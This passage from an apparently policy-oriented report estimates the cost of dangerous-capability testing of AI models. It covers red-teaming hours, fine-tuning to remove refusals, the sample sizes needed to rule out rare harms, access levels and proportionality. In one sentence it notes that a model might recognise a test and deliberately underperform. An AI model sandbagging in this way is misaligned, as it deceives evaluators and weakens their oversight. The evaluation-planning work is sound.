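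- T is the number of tasks, K the attempts at each, V the number of versions of the model, and c the computing cost of one attempt. A domain with several kinds of task needs this product for each kind.
- H is the staff hours spent on elicitation, red-teaming, reading records and writing up, and w is the cost of one hour, including overheads.
- P is the cost of trials with human participants.

The total is the four domain costs plus S, the shared costs. S covers secure machines, project management, agreeing terms with the developer and making altered versions of the model. The budget leaves out the time the developer's staff spend helping an outside evaluator.

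### Inputs

Light testing consists of automated tests on the released version only. Medium testing adds long agentic tasks, more attempts, a version with refusals removed, and red-teaming by experts. Deep testing adds worst-case fine-tuning, human baselines, and trials with people.

| Input | Low | High | Reported or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written answer, with automated grading | $0.01 | $0.05 | Assumed |
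| One short agentic attempt | $0.30 | $2 | Reported, rounded ($0.29 for Kimi K3 on StealthBench, $1.84 on average in HAL) |
| One long agentic attempt | $50 | $100 | Low reported, rounded (UK AISI's $46 estimate for GLM-5.2); high assumed |
| One staff hour | $120 | $200 | Assumed |
| Models that use each test | 10 | 4 | Assumed |
| Computing for worst-case fine-tuning | $100,000 | $1 million | Assumed |
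| Biology uplift trial | $306,000 | $1.72 million | Low uses a reported number of people; the rest assumed |
| Cyber uplift trial | $100,000 | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Persuasion trial | $11,000 | $50,000 | Assumed |

The low and high cases use the same amount of work. All of it is assumed except the 568 expert hours, which is the upper limit for METR's RE-Bench baseline.

| Amount of work | Light | Medium | Deep |
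|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 600 each in CBRN and persuasion | Same | Same |
| Short agentic tasks | 100 each in cyber and autonomy | Same, plus 20 in CBRN | As medium |
| Long agentic tasks | None | 3 each in cyber and autonomy | As medium |
| Attempts at each task | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Versions of the model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Staff hours (CBRN, cyber, autonomy, persuasion) | 40 each | 500, 500, 400, 200 | 1,300, 1,200, 900, 600 |
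| Cost of building tests (same order) | $20,000 each | $200,000, $300,000, $200,000, $100,000 | As medium, plus 568 expert hours each for a human baseline |
| Shared costs | $5,000–10,000 | $40,000–80,000 | $200,000–1.2 million, including fine-tuning |

The budget allows one to five cents per answer because a trillion-parameter model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens each time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates a cost of $0.95 for 225 prompts with 50 answers each, or less than a hundredth of a cent per answer, but those answers were about 300 tokens long.

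For worst-case fine-tuning, $100,000 buys 40,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, or about two weeks on 128 H100s. The high estimate of $1 million matches the low end of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for a hypothetical attacker.

The low figure for the biology trial covers 153 people, as in the 2025 trial, and the high figure covers the 860 needed to detect a modest effect reliably. Both figures are twice the wages estimated earlier, to allow for laboratory space, materials and supervision. The budget has no uplift trial for autonomy because the autonomy tests measure what the model does alone.

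For medium testing in cyber, the low case works out as follows:

$300,000 ÷ 10 + (100 × 10 × 2 × $0.30 + 3 × 10 × 2 × $50) + 500 × $120 = $30,000 + $3,600 + $60,000 = $93,600

Of the 500 staff hours, about 120 go on trying out prompts and tools. Red-teaming takes another 120, which is three weeks' work for one person. Reading a tenth of the 2,060 records at 15 minutes each takes about 50 hours. The remaining 210 are for tracing broken tasks, analysing the results and writing the report.

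### Totals

| | Light | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | $7,000–13,000 | $80,000–151,000 | $490,000–2.06 million |
| Cyber | $7,000–14,000 | $94,000–185,000 | $292,000–573,000 |
| Autonomy | $7,000–14,000 | $72,000–140,000 | $146,000–288,000 |
| Persuasion | $7,000–13,000 | $34,000–66,000 | $100,000–225,000 |
| Shared costs | $5,000–10,000 | $40,000–80,000 | $200,000–1.2 million |
| Total | $33,000–64,000 | $320,000–622,000 | $1.2–4.3 million |

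In the medium budget, running the model costs only $7,600 to $22,000, or 2–4% of the total, while staff account for 50–60%. Adding two open-weight comparison models at similar prices would double the computing bill but barely change the total, so an evaluator has little financial reason to skip them. Expensive closed models would add more.

The number of models each test is used on matters much more. If the evaluator built all the medium tests for this model alone, the low total would rise from $320,000 to just over $1 million. This is a strong argument for permanent testing institutes over one-off projects.

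Persuasion testing looks cheap at the light and medium depths because neither includes a trial with people. Moving the $11,000 trial from deep to medium is probably the best value in the budget. It would raise the low total by about 3%, plus some staff time.

The biology trial accounts for a quarter of the low estimate for deep testing and 40% of the high one, and it would probably not finish before the release. Without it, deep testing would cost $0.9–2.6 million. The CBRN figure would still cover mostly biology. Radiological and nuclear work would need other specialists, some with security clearances, and nobody has published prices for that.

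### How many attempts are worth buying

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model completes a certain kind of attack in fewer than 1% of attempts. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts would be 0.99^n. This falls below 5% at 299 attempts, so 299 attempts without a success rule out a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formula for a rate p:

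n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up, or about 3 ÷ p when p is small

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses their use of it for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. The true rate can still be above zero after a clean result. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has about a 22% chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts.

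At the prices above, 300 short agentic attempts cost $90–600, and 300 long ones cost $15,000–30,000. The evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to rule out a success rate of 0.1%. These cost $900–6,000 for short tasks and $150,000–300,000 for long ones, nearly half the medium budget. The medium budget allows ten attempts at each long task, which is enough to rule out only success rates above about 26%.

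Measuring a rate precisely is a different problem from ruling one out. With n independent attempts and a success rate p, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model succeeds half the time, 100 attempts measure its success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Halving that error to 2.5 points takes 400 attempts, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. For long tasks, this raises the cost from $5,000–10,000 to $20,000–40,000.

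Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Three thousand attempts at one simulated network, though informative about that network, reveal little about how the model would perform on another. Broadwater acknowledges that even repeated answers to a single prompt may be related because they share the same model and service. The formulas therefore give a lower bound on the number of attempts needed.

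Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean attempts cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test, cuts those odds by only about a quarter. Clean results on ordinary benchmarks are therefore fair evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones.

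Better elicitation can substitute for more attempts. Kaur imagines a red team that would get a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If that team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to match this if the two possible harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. If a red team instead succeeds against 90% of both safe and dangerous models, its failure is no evidence that a model is safe.

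Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and no red team has measured its own, but they suggest when to pay for people. A 120-hour campaign costs $14,400–24,000. Running 4,400 written prompts costs at most $220, not counting the work of writing them, while 4,400 long agentic attempts would cost $220,000–440,000. Skilled red-teamers are therefore better value where each attempt is expensive. Once the model has done something dangerous and a second person has reproduced it, more attempts aren't needed to show that it can, and the evaluator would do better to spend the money on tasks with no successes yet.

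The evidence that repetition reveals hidden problems is weaker than it looks. Broadwater gave models 90 risky prompts, first three times each and then 100 times each. Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the short test. Over 100 repeats, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 7.8%. Broadwater attributes the difference to repetition, but more repeats make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under the paper's scoring rule, Gemma's results in the long test would give a score of about 0.88, so something else, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the two tests. Most of gpt-oss-20b's failures were also gibberish, which isn't evidence of a dangerous ability.

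Broadwater's observation that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 repeats is more useful for budgeting. It applies to fairly common failures, because a failure that happens once in a thousand answers will usually not appear in 50 repeats.

### Sharing the medium budget among four evaluators

Four evaluators could take one domain each, all test everything, or take one each and have a second team repeat a sample. The calculation needs a few more assumptions:

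- A team that takes one domain pays half the shared costs of a team that takes all four, because it still needs its own agreement, secure machines and management.
- When all four teams test everything, each pays the full shared costs and builds its own tests.
- A second team repeats a tenth of the attempts in each domain and spends 60 staff hours setting them up and comparing results.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Cross-checking |
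|---|---|---|
| One domain each | $360,000–702,000 | None |
| All test everything | $1.28–2.49 million | Four separate results in every domain |
| One domain each, with a repeated sample | $389,000–752,000 | A second result for a tenth of the attempts |

The repeated sample adds only 7–8% to the cost of dividing the domains. In cyber, for example, the second team could attempt each of the 100 short tasks once with each version of the model. Those 200 attempts would usually expose a gap of about seven percentage points or more between the teams' scores. The comparison should catch a limit on answer length or a parsing fault like the one that lowered Singapore's maths score, but only if the second team sets up the tests afresh instead of copying the first team's settings. It would not reveal that the tasks are poor or that the first team's red-teamers missed something.

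The value of cross-checking depends on how often evaluators make mistakes, which nobody has measured. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in a domain without noticing. If each of the four teams tests one domain, there is a 34% chance that at least one result is badly wrong. If the repeated sample catches half the mistakes, this falls to 19%. If all four teams test everything and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are all wrong about the same domain is negligible, but someone still has to work out which team is right when they disagree.

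Real mistakes are not fully independent, because evaluators often use the same public tests, software and automated graders. If a quarter of the mistakes come from something that all four teams share, there is still about a 10% chance of a bad result in at least one domain, however many teams repeat the work. Sharing one set of tests would reduce the cost of full duplication to $1.04–1.89 million, but the teams would then also share any flaws in those tests.

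Staffing may limit testing more than money does. Medium testing takes 1,600 staff hours, or ten people working full-time for 20 business days. If each of the four teams takes one domain, the largest teams need about three people each. If every team tests everything, they need 40 people in total, including four separate groups of biologists and four of hackers. That many suitable people may not be available in the same month.

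On these figures, the repeated sample is the best use of a little extra money. Going on to full duplication would cost another $0.9–1.7 million. It would make more sense to duplicate a single domain, perhaps the one whose first results are closest to a danger threshold.

### Access levels and time frames

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside evaluators, each including everything in the level before.

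| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, visible reasoning, versions from earlier in training, a version without refusals, filters switched off | Outline of the training data, safety measures, standing instructions to the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next words, control over how the model chooses words | Tool settings, methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
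| AL3 | All internal activity, training with the evaluator's own objectives | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. In this budget, AL1 is enough for medium testing, but deep testing needs AL2 for the fine-tuning.

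The time frames fit the budget reasonably well. About three people can do the 500 hours of medium-depth cyber testing in 20 business days. Finishing in five days would take 12 or 13 people, and they couldn't simply divide the work, because red-teamers learn from the early results. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

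Current practice often falls short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators, for example, got one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some arrangements, such as a week of testing with fine-tuning access, fit none of the three levels. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, but readers then learn little from a single label about what the evaluator could do. They also acknowledge that they relied on public information about current access, and that others may read the European code of practice differently.

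The access levels matter less after an open-weight model's release, because outsiders then have almost everything except the developer's private information. More access also doesn't guarantee deeper testing, since an evaluator with AL3 access could still run only the light tests.

Deeper access could reduce the number of attempts, because evaluators who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can estimate its performance from fewer samples. The saving is probably largest on short answers, which are already the cheapest item in the budget.

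### Suitable, necessary and balanced

European law requires public bodies to act proportionately. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to the tests that a regulator may demand from a developer. Several of them work for the European AI Office. A proportionate test has to meet three conditions:

- It is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in ability, relate to a particular harm and follow sound measurement practice.
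- It is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome.
- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides.

A test's burden includes the cost of developing and running it, as well as its intrusiveness, such as disruption to the developer's service. The budget formula covers the cost but not the intrusiveness.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require the others only if the model does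 well.

Testing in stages could save a lot of money. Suppose an institute receives ten models and light testing rules out seven. Light tests of all ten and medium tests of the other three would cost about $1.3 million in the low case, compared with $3.2 million for medium tests of all ten. The institute should decide separately for each domain whether a model needs medium tests.

Cheap screening works only if a model that fails lacks the capability being tested. A model may instead fail because the evaluator gave it poor tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Mougan and colleagues require the model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously", so the evaluator has to do some elicitation even at the light stage. With open weights, the evaluator also has to finish every stage before release.

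All three cyber tests pass the necessity condition, because each provides something that the others cannot provide more cheaply. The choice therefore depends on the balance between information and burden, and Mougan and colleagues concede that how to weigh them is an unsolved problem. They also want regulators to consider the developer's size. That is fair to a small company, but a hacking tool is equally dangerous whoever publishes it. A public subsidy for testing would solve this better than a lighter test.

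### Distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues set the depth of testing by comparing a model with the best closed models. They ask for intensive treatment of models ahead of that frontier, standardised tests of models that match it, and simplified treatment of models well behind it. These tiers would correspond roughly to deep, medium and light testing in the budget.

Basing the depth of testing on a model's distance from the frontier makes sense when money is limited, but the standard falls as the frontier advances. If two equally dangerous models were released a year apart, the first could get deep testing and the second only light testing. Like OpenAI's team, Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up, and they want developers to review their release thresholds periodically. They also say that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level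 of ability than a closed one. That absolute standard seems a better basis for deciding the depth of testing than distance from the frontier, which could still help evaluators decide which models to test first.

It is also unclear whether the simplified evaluation includes the hostile fine-tuning that Tse and colleagues call necessary. Including even $100,000 of it would bring the lightest tier to at least four times the light budget's low total, while leaving it out would contradict the claim that it is necessary. A reasonable compromise would be to remove refusals from every model, which costs a few hundred dollars in computing, and reserve specialised fine-tuning for models that then score near a danger threshold.

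### Weighted red-team hours

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking regulation, in which riskier assets require more capital. The proposal concerns models that companies use internally, but evaluators could apply the same measure before publishing weights. It multiplies each team's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access, both at most 1, and adds up the results:

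weighted hours = Σ (hours × independence × access)

Mehta gives a hypothetical example:

| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example sets a minimum of 1,000 weighted hours for the riskiest models, so this one needs 412 more. The developer's own staff would have to work another 1,373 hours to make up the difference, which would cost about $165,000 at $120 an hour. An independent institute with the same limited access as in the table would need 1,030 hours, or about $124,000. With full access to the weights, it would need only 412 hours, or about $49,000. The measure gives developers a financial reason to bring in outside testers and give them full access.

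However, Mehta chose the weights as placeholders, and the result depends heavily on them. If the developer's own hours had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,068 and the model would pass without further testing. Mehta also describes the hours as weighted by the red-teamers' capability, but the formula has no term for it, so a beginner's hour counts as much as an hour from one of SecureBio's virologists.

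Counting hours also rewards time spent even when it produces no information. A team that repeats attacks others have already tried still adds to the total, and Mehta suggests discounting these repeats. Someone would then have to decide which repeats are useful checks and which are waste. In the medium budget, a tenth of the attempts are deliberate repeats under the third way of sharing the work. A strict discount would penalise them, even though they are the cheapest protection against mistakes.
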